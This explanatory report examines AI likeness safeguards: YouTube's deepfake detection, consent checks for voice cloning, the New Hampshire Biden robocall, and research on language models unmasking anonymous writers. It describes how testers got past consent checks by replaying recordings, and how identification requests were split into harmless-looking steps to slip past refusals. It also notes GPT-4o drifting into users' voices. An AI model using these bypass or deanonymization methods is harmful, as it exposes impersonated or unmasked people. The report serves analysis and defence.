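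The March pilot blurred that separation. Leslie Miller, a YouTube vice-president, said it was "really about the integrity of the public conversation", according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). But the politician first decides whether to report a match. A mayor who finds a fake of himself carrying a child out of a flood can archive the match and let voters keep believing it. He can also report every sketch that mocks him, although YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* commits the company to preserving satire of world leaders. YouTube declined to name the participants, so outsiders cannot check how particular politicians use the tool.

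TikTok introduced a similar system for politicians and government officials in November 2026. They prove their identity through a certified outside service, according to Kitson (2026) in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*.

### False matches and missing figures

A match on YouTube can be wrong in two ways. The software may find the creator's face in a genuine recording, such as a clip that another channel reposted from the creator's own video. YouTube warns users about this and does not remove such clips under its privacy rules, though the creator may have a copyright claim. The software may also match a different person who looks similar.

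Mistakes about identity are hard to avoid at YouTube's scale. Suppose that 3 million people have enrolled, that new uploads contain 20 million faces a day, and that the software wrongly matches a face to any given enrolled person once in 100 million comparisons. The calculation is then:

3,000,000 × 20,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 600,000 false matches a day

The average enrolled person would be shown a stranger's face by mistake once every five days, which is a small nuisance. That rate would stay the same however many others enrolled, but each enrolment would raise the share of uploaded faces that match someone by mistake. The same would happen with a face-matching check on Grok's pictures. YouTube can let its software show too many matches rather than too few because the enrolled person looks at each one before filing anything.

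YouTube has published no figures on accuracy. Amjad Hanif, who runs its creator products, said early tests had gone well, according to CNBC's *YouTube's new AI deepfake tracking tool is alarming experts and creators* (2025). He also said creators request few removals, and that they most often decide they are fine with a video. Agents and rights advocates told CNBC that confusion and lack of awareness better explain the low number of requests.

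Both explanations could be true, and genuine footage in the lists would also lower the number of requests. To tell them apart, YouTube would have to publish how many matches are fakes and how many removal requests it grants. Even these figures would not include the fakes that the software missed. YouTube's help page instructs users who find one to report it by hand.

One creator's experience suggests that individual creators can differ greatly from the average. Mikhail Varshavski, a physician with more than 14 million subscribers who appears as Doctor Mike, told CNBC that he reviews dozens of manipulated videos a week. He first came across a fake of himself in a TikTok video promoting a "miracle" supplement. YouTube's tool searches only YouTube, so someone in his position needs a separate arrangement with every platform.

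For most people the tool has covered only faces. On December 4 YouTube began adding a search for imitations of artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). In the autumn it had also promised to add speaking voices before the end of the year (Stout, 2026, *Made on YouTube 2026*).

### The privacy cost of enrolment

YouTube needs a record of a person's face to find copies of it. It stores the video of the face, the person's full legal name and the template for up to three years after they last signed in. It deletes this data if the person turns the tool off. Details from the ID also go into the person's Google payments profile, where they can delete them.

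In December 2025 several experts told CNBC that the sign-up terms could allow Google to train its AI models on this data, because they referred to a general privacy policy that allows training on public content, including biometric information. YouTube replied that Google had never done so, and that it would consider clearer wording but keep the underlying policy. YouTube now states on its help page that Google's generative models will not be trained on the enrolment data without the person's consent. A separate, optional checkbox allows YouTube to use the templates to improve the detection software.

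Two of the critics, Dan Neely of Vermillio and Luke Arrigoni of Loti, advised their clients not to enrol. Both run companies that sell likeness protection, so they have a commercial interest in that advice. Arrigoni's concern is still reasonable, because a record linking a legal name to precise measurements of a face would help someone build a convincing fake, and people can't change their faces after a leak as they can a password.

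People who never enrolled also give up some privacy, though less than those who did. To find enrolled faces, the software has to scan everyone else's in each new video, including children's. YouTube says it discards these scans immediately and cannot use them to identify anyone. It relies on consent for enrolled people, and for everyone else on "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that does not require consent.

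YouTube's tool works poorly for some of the people who need it most. A creator who performs under a pseudonym has to give YouTube her legal name, and if several people enrol through one channel, YouTube shows that name to everyone authorised to review the channel's matches. According to its help page, YouTube restricts the tool to people over 18, so a 15-year-old whose classmates post a fake of her has to find the video herself and file an ordinary privacy complaint.

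## Voice cloning: proving that the speaker agreed

YouTube can look for a fake only after somebody has posted it. A company that sells voice cloning, the building of an artificial copy of a voice from a recording, can act earlier. Its customers have to supply a sample of the voice they want to copy, and the company can refuse to build the clone until the speaker agrees. If the speaker records that agreement aloud, the company can compare the recording with the sample.

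Speechify, whose main product reads text aloud, needs 5 to 60 seconds of recorded speech to clone a voice, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Anyone who talks through a holiday video and posts it has published enough speech for a clone.

### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification software compares the two recordings and judges whether the same person is speaking in both. A neural network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes how the voice sounds, largely independent of the words spoken. Developers train the network to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for recordings of different people.

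The software then calculates a similarity score. Suppose that an embedding had only three numbers, and that the network scales each list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1. To get the score, multiply the numbers in the same position and add the results:

Sample: (0.8, 0.6, 0)
Consent recording by the same woman: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
Score: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96

Recording by a stranger: (0, 0.6, 0.8)
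Score: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

Identical lists would score 1. The company must choose a score above which it accepts that the voices match. Suppose five honest customers clone their own voices and score 0.91, 0.84, 0.78, 0.66 and 0.58. Five impostors submit somebody else's voice, read the consent phrase themselves and score 0.69, 0.52, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.12.

| Threshold | Honest customers rejected | Impostors accepted |
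|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Real systems separate voices much better than this, but they face the same trade-off. A cloning company has good reason to set the threshold high, because a false accept lets a stranger clone somebody's voice, while a false reject only means that someone with a cold has to spend a minute reading the phrase again. The company also has to limit retries, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an impostor who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through.

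Even a high threshold does little against someone who already has a clone of the victim's voice. They can make the clone read the consent phrase, and it may score as high as the victim would because it copies the features that the embedding measures. To stop this, the company needs a separate synthetic-speech detector, a classifier that looks for traces that generating software leaves in a recording.

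### From a ticked box to a fresh phrase

The simplest check is a box that customers tick to confirm they have the right to clone the voice. This is attested consent, which OpenAI also used for photos of other people in Sora. It does not stop anyone from making the clone.

A company can instead require a recording in which the speaker states their consent. This is harder to fake, because few people have said such a sentence in public. But if the sentence never changes, a single recording of it can be reused. Requiring a new phrase for each attempt prevents this. Sora's users, for example, read out numbers when they enrolled their faces and voices.

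The phrase can also record what the speaker agreed to. *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a demonstration by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the speaker's phrase names the model that will copy the voice. The model does not start until the system recognises the phrase. A narrator can therefore agree to one audiobook tool without agreeing to others.

Suppose a man wants to clone the voice of a woman who has not agreed. What he needs depends on the check:

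| What he does | Ticked box | Fixed sentence, only the words checked | Fresh phrase, words and voice checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads an old clip of her | Gets the clone | Stopped | Stopped |
| Also reads the sentence himself | Unnecessary | Gets the clone | Stopped |
| Also plays another clone of her reading it | Unnecessary | Gets the clone | Gets the clone unless a detector catches it |

### Six services in Consumer Reports' test

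Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a comparison of six voice cloning services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio, as any stranger could. Justin Brookman, the organisation's head of technology policy, told a Senate committee that four of the six services let the researchers do this easily (Brookman, 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*).

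| Service | Check on consent | Name or email enough for an account? |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar statement | No |
| Speechify | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| PlayHT | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| Lovo | Ticked box or similar statement | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Recording made in real time | No |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Yes |

According to NBC Miami, the researchers got around Resemble AI's requirement by playing a recording from a computer. IT Brew (2025) reports that Descript's check was easy to bypass, while NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective and difficult to falsify without a clone from another service. The two accounts differ little in practice, because four other services in the test would supply that clone to anyone who ticked a box.

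Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the test's limits: the sample was small, the study relied partly on companies' own reports, and some companies did not reply. These limits matter when comparing the better services, but they hardly affect the finding about the other four, because an unverified checkbox would have let through any voice.

Consumer Reports also recommended that companies collect customers' credit card details so that investigators could trace a fraudulent recording. These details are useful even when consent checks fail, although criminals can use stolen cards. ElevenLabs already charged $5 for a clone, which Biometric Update considered a minor barrier.

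### What the companies have changed

Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025 and the service closed at the end of that year, according to *Top 7 PlayHT alternatives in 2026*, a marketing page from ElevenLabs, a competitor.

According to its safety page, ElevenLabs requires what it calls technological verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. It had already told Consumer Reports that it used a "voice CAPTCHA", yet the researchers could clone their colleague's voice by making a statement. The stronger check evidently did not cover the tool they used, and a check on one tool does little to prevent cloning without consent if the same company offers another tool with a weaker check.

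Speechify has changed the most. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, addressed a complaint about the company to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had tested Speechify Studio, a product for making voiceovers. Studio now asked users to read out a script, but it accepted a recording of different words that the testers played, and users could avoid the script by uploading a file. A complaint presents only one side, but anyone with a subscription could repeat this test.

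In August Speechify announced a real check for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its voices. Under the old system, a developer supplied the speaker's name and email address. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* sets out the steps that replaced it on September 23:

1. The developer requests a phrase for a named speaker. The phrase works only once and soon expires.
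2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud, and the developer submits this recording with the voice sample.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording and rejects it if the words differ from the phrase.
4. It also rejects the recording if the voice differs from the one in the sample.

This would have stopped the Consumer Reports researchers, who had only public recordings. But Speechify lists three reasons for rejecting a recording (wrong words, wrong voice and unusable audio), and synthetic speech isn't one of them, so a good clone made elsewhere may pass. The change also leaves existing clones in place, including any that customers obtained with a false statement. The migration guide is for developers who use the API and doesn't mention Studio, where the students found the problem.

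Consent to cloning also doesn't determine what the clone will say. According to Speechify's release notes, a voice cloned on a paid plan can speak 48 languages. A woman who reads out one English phrase may later hear her clone praising a politician in Japanese. People who let Sora use their likeness could at least see each video of themselves and delete it.

Speechify now refuses to clone voices in some jurisdictions. It determines the jurisdiction from the location of the computer that sends the request, which for an app is usually the developer's server. A user in a blocked jurisdiction could therefore clone a voice through an app whose server is elsewhere.

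### Allowing only preset voices

A company can avoid asking for consent each time by offering only a few voices, each from an actor who has already agreed. OpenAI did this when it gave GPT-4o a voice in 2024. The model could imitate other speakers, so OpenAI trained it to answer in the preset voices. OpenAI also added a classifier that checked the audio as the model produced it and ended the conversation if the voice was not the chosen one.

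The classifier had to catch accidents as well as misuse. In rare cases during testing, the model had unintentionally begun to speak in the user's voice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the classifier caught every meaningful deviation in the company's tests, a recall of 1.0. Its precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages.

OpenAI did not publish the share of test conversations that contained a deviation. If half did, the English figures mean the classifier wrongly cut off about 4% of normal conversations. Precision would be much lower in everyday use, where deviations are rare. OpenAI acknowledged that it was disconnecting more conversations than necessary in languages other than English.

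This approach suits an assistant, which doesn't need to sound like a particular person. It would be useless to a man who is losing his voice to illness and wants to keep speaking with it. The preset voices also protect only against copying, so a scammer can still have one read a fake message from a bank.

OpenAI's tests also covered the risk that a model could identify a person from their voice, for example an anonymous caller to a radio programme. The company trained GPT-4o to refuse such requests, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. The model may still answer if the recording itself reveals who is speaking.

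OpenAI's newer voice models, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version, can listen and speak at the same time. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes software that checks requests and replies during the conversation and can interrupt or end it. In tests without these protections, testers tried to make the models imitate people, and OpenAI concluded that the models already followed its policy on cloning and impersonation. It therefore focused on other risks, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. But it published no precision or recall for unauthorised voices, so outsiders can't compare the new models with GPT-4o on these measures. OpenAI has since published a card for an updated version, GPT-Live-1.1.

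### Recognising a clone afterwards

Once a recording is circulating, listeners have to judge for themselves whether it is real, and many can't. Consumer Reports collected accounts from members whom callers had tried to deceive with a familiar voice. One man believed he was speaking to his nephew, despite having spent more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence work. He had no proof that software had produced the voice, and the caller also knew family details, which would make any imitation more convincing.

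Detecting a cloned voice is harder on a phone call than in a consent check, where the company can require a clean recording and reject a bad file. Traditional phone lines cut off sound above about 3,400 hertz, and compression removes further detail, so some of the traces that a detector looks for may be gone. A detector trained on English speech and last year's cloning software may also do worse on Portuguese or on a clone from a new model.

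Watermarks remove some of this guesswork. Since July 2026 OpenAI has put Google's SynthID watermark in supported GPT-Live audio, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Speechify offers a public checker, partly to comply with a California law, but it detects only Speechify's own watermark, so a negative result doesn't mean that the recording is real. Checkers also need an audio file, so they can't help someone who didn't record the call.

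### The New Hampshire robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. The call said, "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," and told Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary doesn't prevent anyone from voting in the general election.

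In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, describes how the calls were made. A political consultant named Steve Kramer wrote the script and included the word "malarkey", which he regarded as Biden's catchphrase. He emailed it to an acquaintance at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. The acquaintance made the recording with ElevenLabs' software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150. By the following evening, a calling company had placed 9,581 calls.

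The recording wronged Biden, who had not authorised it and whose supporters were asking voters to write his name on the ballot. It also wronged the voters by misleading them about their votes. The FCC recognised both kinds of victim in February 2024, when it noted that voice cloning "can uniquely harm consumers and those whose voice is cloned."

Kramer also harmed a third victim by making the calls appear to come from a phone number belonging to the family of a former state party chair who was running the write-in campaign. He chose the number deliberately, and the message told people to call it if they wanted no more calls.

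It is unclear how much the calls damaged the election. Kramer disputed that they had kept people from voting and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, according to Fortune (2024). But Biden could have won easily even if some of his voters had stayed at home.

The penalties had little to do with the cloned voice. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the misleading caller ID, which is an offence whatever the call's content. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million (WBUR, 2024). Kramer admitted arranging the calls, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, 2025). Some states have since passed laws specifically on election deepfakes.

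Requiring the speaker to read out a new phrase as proof of consent would have protected both Biden and the voters. Kramer's acquaintance could find hours of Biden's speeches, but he could not get the president to read the phrase. ElevenLabs could have run this check without understanding the script or knowing that there was an election. The acquaintance might have turned to a different service, or to free software on his own computer, where no company would ask for consent. But that would have taken more skill, and Kramer was in a hurry.

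### Protected voices and invented ones

ElevenLabs responded by banning the account used to make the recording. In February 2024, according to GZERO Media, the company added a list of "no-go" voices, including those of candidates for president or prime minister in the United States and Britain. By 2025, Biometric Update reported, the list covered hundreds of public figures. In principle, a company can apply such a list by comparing each new sample with an embedding of every protected voice. Politicians do not have to enrol, because the company can use recordings of their speeches.

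Such lists haven't always worked. *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (Huo, 2024) describes a May 2024 report in which popular cloning tools still let users impersonate political leaders. Speechify Studio asked users to tick a box confirming that the voice did not belong to a celebrity or politician. The Consumer Federation of America's testers still cloned Biden's voice there from one of his speeches and made the clone repeat the New Hampshire message word for word. Speechify's blog also promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which the product labelled only "Mr. President".

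Even a list that works covers only famous people. Brookman mentions a school athletic director in Maryland who reportedly cloned his principal's voice and made it say racist and antisemitic things, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance. The principal would not have been on any company's list, but a consent check would have protected him as well as it protects famous people.

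A list of blocked voices works better than a consent check against impressionists. An impressionist can record a sample in Biden's voice and then read the consent phrase in the same voice. He passes the check because the words and voices match, and he did agree. The list might catch him because the sample resembles Biden. But it would also stop him if he wanted the clone for a comedy show, and a longer list would block more customers by mistake, as in face matching.

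Neither safeguard would have helped if Kramer had used an invented speaker. Suppose the call had come from a woman at a made-up "voter information line", in a preset voice recorded by an actor who had agreed to every use of it. There would be no impersonated person to ask for consent or compare the voice with. Fewer voters would probably have listened, since the message depended on Biden's authority, but those who believed it would have been misled in the same way.

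To detect such calls, a company has to examine the text. Consumer Reports recommends blocking phrases that scammers commonly use. The Federation's testers found no sign of such a filter at Speechify, where cloned voices read out a demand for unpaid tax, a boss's request for photos of gift card codes and a panicked grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail. A filter could recognise these scripts fairly easily, although it would sometimes stop a bank from making a training video about fraud. The New Hampshire script is harder to filter because most of it is ordinary campaign talk about Republicans and the value of a vote. A filter strict enough to block it would probably also block a real campaign asking its supporters to sit out a primary.

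## Language models that identify people from anonymous text

When a user asks a chatbot to work out who wrote an anonymous post, the company that runs the chatbot cannot ask the author for consent. The request contains only text written under an invented username, with no name, face or voice, and the author's identity is unknown unless the chatbot succeeds. A voice-cloning company, by contrast, can check consent with the person speaking in the sample.

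In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models succeed at identifying people from anonymous text. The team, led from ETH Zurich, removed the names from hundreds of online accounts, then used commercially available models to identify the owners.

### Clues and practical obscurity

Removing a name from a record has never guaranteed anonymity. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney calculated that zip code, date of birth and gender together single out 87% of Americans. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings published by Netflix to public IMDb profiles. Both methods needed structured data. Forum posts were safer because somebody had to read them and notice the clues.

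Language models can infer personal details from what people write. If a commenter complains that bakeries in her new city don't sell Franzbrötchen, a Hamburg pastry, a model can guess where she grew up. Lermen and colleagues describe earlier studies in which models inferred people's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. In one of them, a system called AutoProfiler got 85% to 92% of such traits right, but its developers still searched LinkedIn by hand to match the traits to a name. Well over a million people have grown up in Hamburg, so that trait alone identifies nobody, and the harm begins when a combination of traits fits only one person.

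Until recently, most people could rely on practical obscurity, the protection they have when public information about them is too scattered or laborious to collect. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when it denied journalists an FBI summary of a man's criminal record, although local courts and police stations held much of the same information in public files. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people could ask search engines to drop certain results for their names, even if the original pages stayed online.

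AI has made it much cheaper to collect information about a person. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent, a model that can search the web and take other steps by itself, investigated consenting volunteers. It matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost. According to *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (爱范儿, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, three private investigators spent an average of $284 to answer 55% of the questions about a volunteer correctly. The agent reached the same score for $16 and 78% for $70. The comparison covered only seven volunteers and was limited to online research, whereas investigators can normally also knock on doors.

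Cheap investigation can also silence people who are never investigated. A civil servant who criticises her ministry under a pseudonym may stop writing once she learns that unmasking her could cost only $16. If many people do the same, public discussion becomes less frank, which is a diffuse harm separate from the harm to each person unmasked.

### An agent that searches the web

Lermen and colleagues tested an agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers could check whether the agent had found the right person. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and personal links, but kept details such as employers and hobbies. The agent then searched the web and either named someone or declined to guess. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

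Here recall is the share of people whom the agent named correctly, and precision is the share of its guesses that were right.

| People to identify | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 (67%) | 25 | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 (52%) | 5 | 72% |
| Reddit users discussing careers | 36 | 9 (25%) | 1 | 90% |
| Scientists in Anthropic's interviews | 33 | 9 (27%) | 2 | 82% |

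The Hacker News result probably overstates the risk to careful users, as the researchers acknowledge. People who put a LinkedIn link in their profile aren't hiding, and they may mention their employer more freely than a whistleblower would. The career discussions were harder because many posts contained only generic talk about software.

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that an AI tool had conducted with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works and notified Anthropic. Lermen and colleagues chose 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. These scientists were the only truly anonymous people in their study, so they had no confirmed identities to check against. They judged the matches themselves and rejected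 two because the interviews contradicted the academic profiles.

The rate for the whole collection is much lower. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Most of the professionals interviewed were not scientists, and a shop manager is less likely than a chemist to have published a paper that a model can find.

### Matching two sets of profiles

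In their other setting, Lermen and colleagues assumed that an attacker already has two collections of profiles, such as LinkedIn pages with names and forum accounts without them. The task is to find the pairs that belong to the same person. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads each person's posts and lists revealing details, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. Another model turns each list into an embedding. As with voices, this is a list of numbers, but here it represents meaning. Software then finds the candidates with the most similar numbers.
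3. A language model compares the person with a shortlist of candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system ranks its guesses by confidence and drops the weaker ones.

For comparison, the researchers adapted Narayanan and Shmatikov's method, which compares tables of attributes and gives rare attributes more weight. The table shows recall when 99% of the guesses the system keeps are right.

| Profiles to match | People to find | Candidates | Older method | Language models |
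|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn pages and Hacker News accounts | 987 | About 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| The same Reddit users in two groups of film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| The same Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | Close to 0% | About a third |

Most of the gain in the Hacker News test came from the third step. Without it, recall was 4.4%. The 45.1% figure is not very stable, however, because a separate run with the same number of candidates gave 33%.

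The film test was the hardest because the system had only people's opinions about films to work with. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. People become easier to identify as they share more details, even harmless ones.

The older method did so badly partly because it was designed for tables. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared it with language models on Netflix ratings, the data it was made for. Given eight of a person's ratings, the old method and the models all found the right record at least 97% of the time. With only two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 53%, against 56% to 60% for the old method. The main advantage of language models is therefore that they can turn messy writing into data that can be compared.

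The models may also have remembered some of the people. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most models have trained on Reddit and Hacker News. They argue that memory can't explain everything, because longer reasoning improved the results. But Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, found that longer reasoning also helps a model remember. In their tests, Claude Fable 5.2 had no web access or list of candidates. On comments by Reddit users whom it rated a little familiar, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%.

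The same model correctly named the writers of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews of scientific papers. The reviews had never been public. Accuracy depends on how much of a person's writing a model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all, so a private person with a few dozen posts is much safer from this method than a prolific academic.

### How false matches multiply

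An anonymous vet's posts might contain clues that fit one person in 100,000 by chance. If an attacker compares the posts with 1,000 candidates, there is about a 1% chance that at least one stranger among them also fits. With 1 million candidates, about ten strangers fit as well as the vet does, and an attacker who picked one of the eleven at random would usually accuse the wrong person. One more clue that only one person in 100 shares, such as keeping bees, would probably rule out all ten strangers.

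A tenfold larger pool thus requires only one more moderately rare clue, which may be why recall fell slowly as the pool grew. These are the results of Lermen and colleagues for matching LinkedIn and Hacker News at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Recall |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 89,000 | 55% |
| 1 million | 45% (projected) |
| 100 million | 27% (projected) |

The projections come from a line fitted to the measured results, in which N is the number of candidates:

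recall in % = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

The figure falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in N. The last row extrapolates this trend to a pool more than 1,000 times larger than any the researchers tested.

These tests also assume that the right person is always among the candidates. In reality, the owner of an anonymous account may have no LinkedIn profile, and every guess about her is then wrong. Suppose an attack names the right person for 45% of the accounts whose owners are in the pool and a wrong person for 0.45% of them. It also names somebody for 0.5% of the accounts whose owners are not in the pool. For 100,000 anonymous accounts, the results are:

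| Accounts whose owner is in the pool | Right matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45,000 | 450 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 495 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 100 | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The attack is the same in every row. Its precision falls because the number of wrong matches stays at about 500 while the right ones disappear. A classifier's precision falls in the same way when the violations it looks for are rare.

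An attacker can respond by keeping only the most confident guesses. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method would still find about 9% of identifiable people at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is doubtful because 90% precision would require the attack to name a wrong person for only about one in a million accounts without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such accounts, too few to measure so low a rate. Even if the attack made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be one in 2,000. At that rate, among 10 million accounts, it would identify 90 people correctly and name a wrong person for about 5,000 accounts.

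Language models are less reliable at identifying all the anonymous writers on a website than the headline results suggest, but more reliable at identifying one person in a small group. For example, an employer who wants to know which of ten nurses complained about the night shift has only ten candidates and knows that one of them is the writer.

A wrong match harms someone who had nothing to do with the text. Wen and Li studied cases where a model found the right name in its search results but gave a different answer. In 81.6% of these cases, the model named a specific wrong person.

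### Why the request looks harmless

The usual signs that a request concerns a real person are unreliable here. The user may supply no name or photo, and a company can't enrol anonymous accounts for protection without learning who owns them, which would create the record the owners want to avoid. Context helps show that a request concerns a real person, but the attack uses the same context to identify them.

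Summarising someone's posts, finding similar profiles and choosing the best match from a list are everyday tasks. Recruiters do the same with job applications. Li got past existing safeguards by breaking the identification into tasks that each looked harmless. The matching system of Lermen and colleagues also used models from several companies for different steps, so no company saw the whole process. The final answer may be only a record number, which a filter that searches replies for names would miss.

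Models sometimes identify people when the user didn't intend it. Ko and colleagues gave models two small made-up tables, one without names, and asked ordinary business questions, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Only one person appeared in both tables. Claude 4.5 identified that person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. Anthropic's ban on malicious unmasking would not cover an analyst who gets a name by accident.

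Consent checks are circular because a system must identify the author before it can ask for permission. One exception is when a user claims to own the account and wants to test its anonymity. The user could prove ownership by posting a code from that account, which would be a form of verified consent.

### Refusals, data limits and account monitoring

Refusal works better for faces than for text. OpenAI trained its early image-reading models to decline to name people from their faces. The user has to submit a face and ask whose it is, so the model can detect the request without identifying the person. The company can refuse for every stranger's face without checking consent. Anthropic also bans using facial recognition to track people without their consent.

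A developer's rule protects people only from that developer's models. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of how image-reading models handle private information, found moderate to high refusal rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 on English tasks but low rates for the Chinese Qwen3-VL models. These tasks covered more than faces. A model that refuses to name a face can still read a name badge or recognise the view from a hotel window, and banning those uses would make it much less useful.

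A model can infer who wrote almost any detailed text, so it has to refuse to make that inference. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Wen and Li tested an instruction not to identify anyone, using made-up interviews based on real people who had disclosed their identities on Reddit. The instruction cut the average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but the effect differed greatly between models. One model never stated a name, yet the right name still appeared in its search results for 62% of interviews. Of all the replies that withheld a name, 58% still described the person in detail, often by job and institution, and a user could paste that description into a search engine.

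Websites can block automated copying and limit how much data each visitor may download. These measures would hinder an attacker who needs tens of thousands of profiles to match. They would do little against an agent that reads twenty pages about one woman, and nothing against a model that learned her style in training. Large collections of Reddit comments are also publicly available, and Reddit's current limits don't affect them.

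Account monitoring is better suited to large-scale abuse. A customer who summarises 50,000 strangers' posts and compares them with a list of employees leaves a pattern that can't be seen in any single request. But a market-research company may produce a similar pattern. A man looking for his former girlfriend's new account may need only one conversation. Lermen and colleagues suggest such monitoring but doubt that companies can reliably detect misuse when each step looks innocent.

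None of these measures covers models that people run on their own computers. Two of the five strongest set-ups in Wen and Li's tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download. Refusals by commercial chatbots can still stop impulsive users who would not install their own software, and those users may include many of the jealous partners and angry colleagues.

### Two tests of what identifies a person

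The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to information about an identifiable person. Under its preamble, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, by the holder of the data or anyone else, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that a method is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it would take disproportionate effort.

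Under this test, whether information is personal data depends on how hard it is to identify someone in practice, so information can become personal data even if its text stays the same. An interview that only a determined detective could once have traced may become identifiable when an AI agent can do the work for a few dollars. Deleting names then gives little protection. Wen and Li masked names and similar details in 143 made-up interviews whose subjects at least one model had already identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them, because a combination of job, project and date can be as distinctive as a name. Replacing such details with false ones worked better but made the interviews partly untrue.

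The GDPR's test is better suited to deciding whether to publish data, which can rarely be undone, than to deciding whether a chatbot should answer a question. Almost any long personal post might identify its author to somebody, so a chatbot that refused whenever identification was possible would rarely be able to summarise a support forum.

Contextual integrity, a theory developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that fits the setting in which someone shared it. The analysis covers who the information is about, who passes it on, who receives it, what kind of information it is and the terms for sharing it. A nurse who writes about her depression in a patients' forum expects other patients to read it. If a chatbot identifies her as the author to her hospital's manager, the information has moved into a setting with different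 rules, even though the forum was public.

The theory explains why compiling public facts can wrong someone, which a simple division between public and private information does not. The Model Spec's privacy clause similarly permits sharing a mayor's office number but not her mobile number. But to apply the theory to an anonymous post, a chatbot has to know who is asking and how they will use the answer, and the hospital manager can pretend to be another patient.

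People also disagree about what each setting allows. *AgentCIScope* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents based on contextual integrity, describes three kinds of judge. A "privacy fundamentalist" distrusts organisations and accepts some inconvenience to keep details from spreading. A "pragmatist" asks whether the recipient needed the information for the task, and an "unconcerned" judge objects only when something is plainly none of the recipient's business. A company that turns contextual integrity into a rule has to choose between such judges or average their judgments.

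### Good reasons to identify someone

Some people have good reasons to ask a language model who wrote an anonymous text. A journalist may want to know who runs fifty accounts that praise the same mining company. A shop may suspect that a supplier is reviewing its own products. A woman may recognise her brother's phrasing in an anonymous suicide note online, and he could die if the model refuses to help her identify him.

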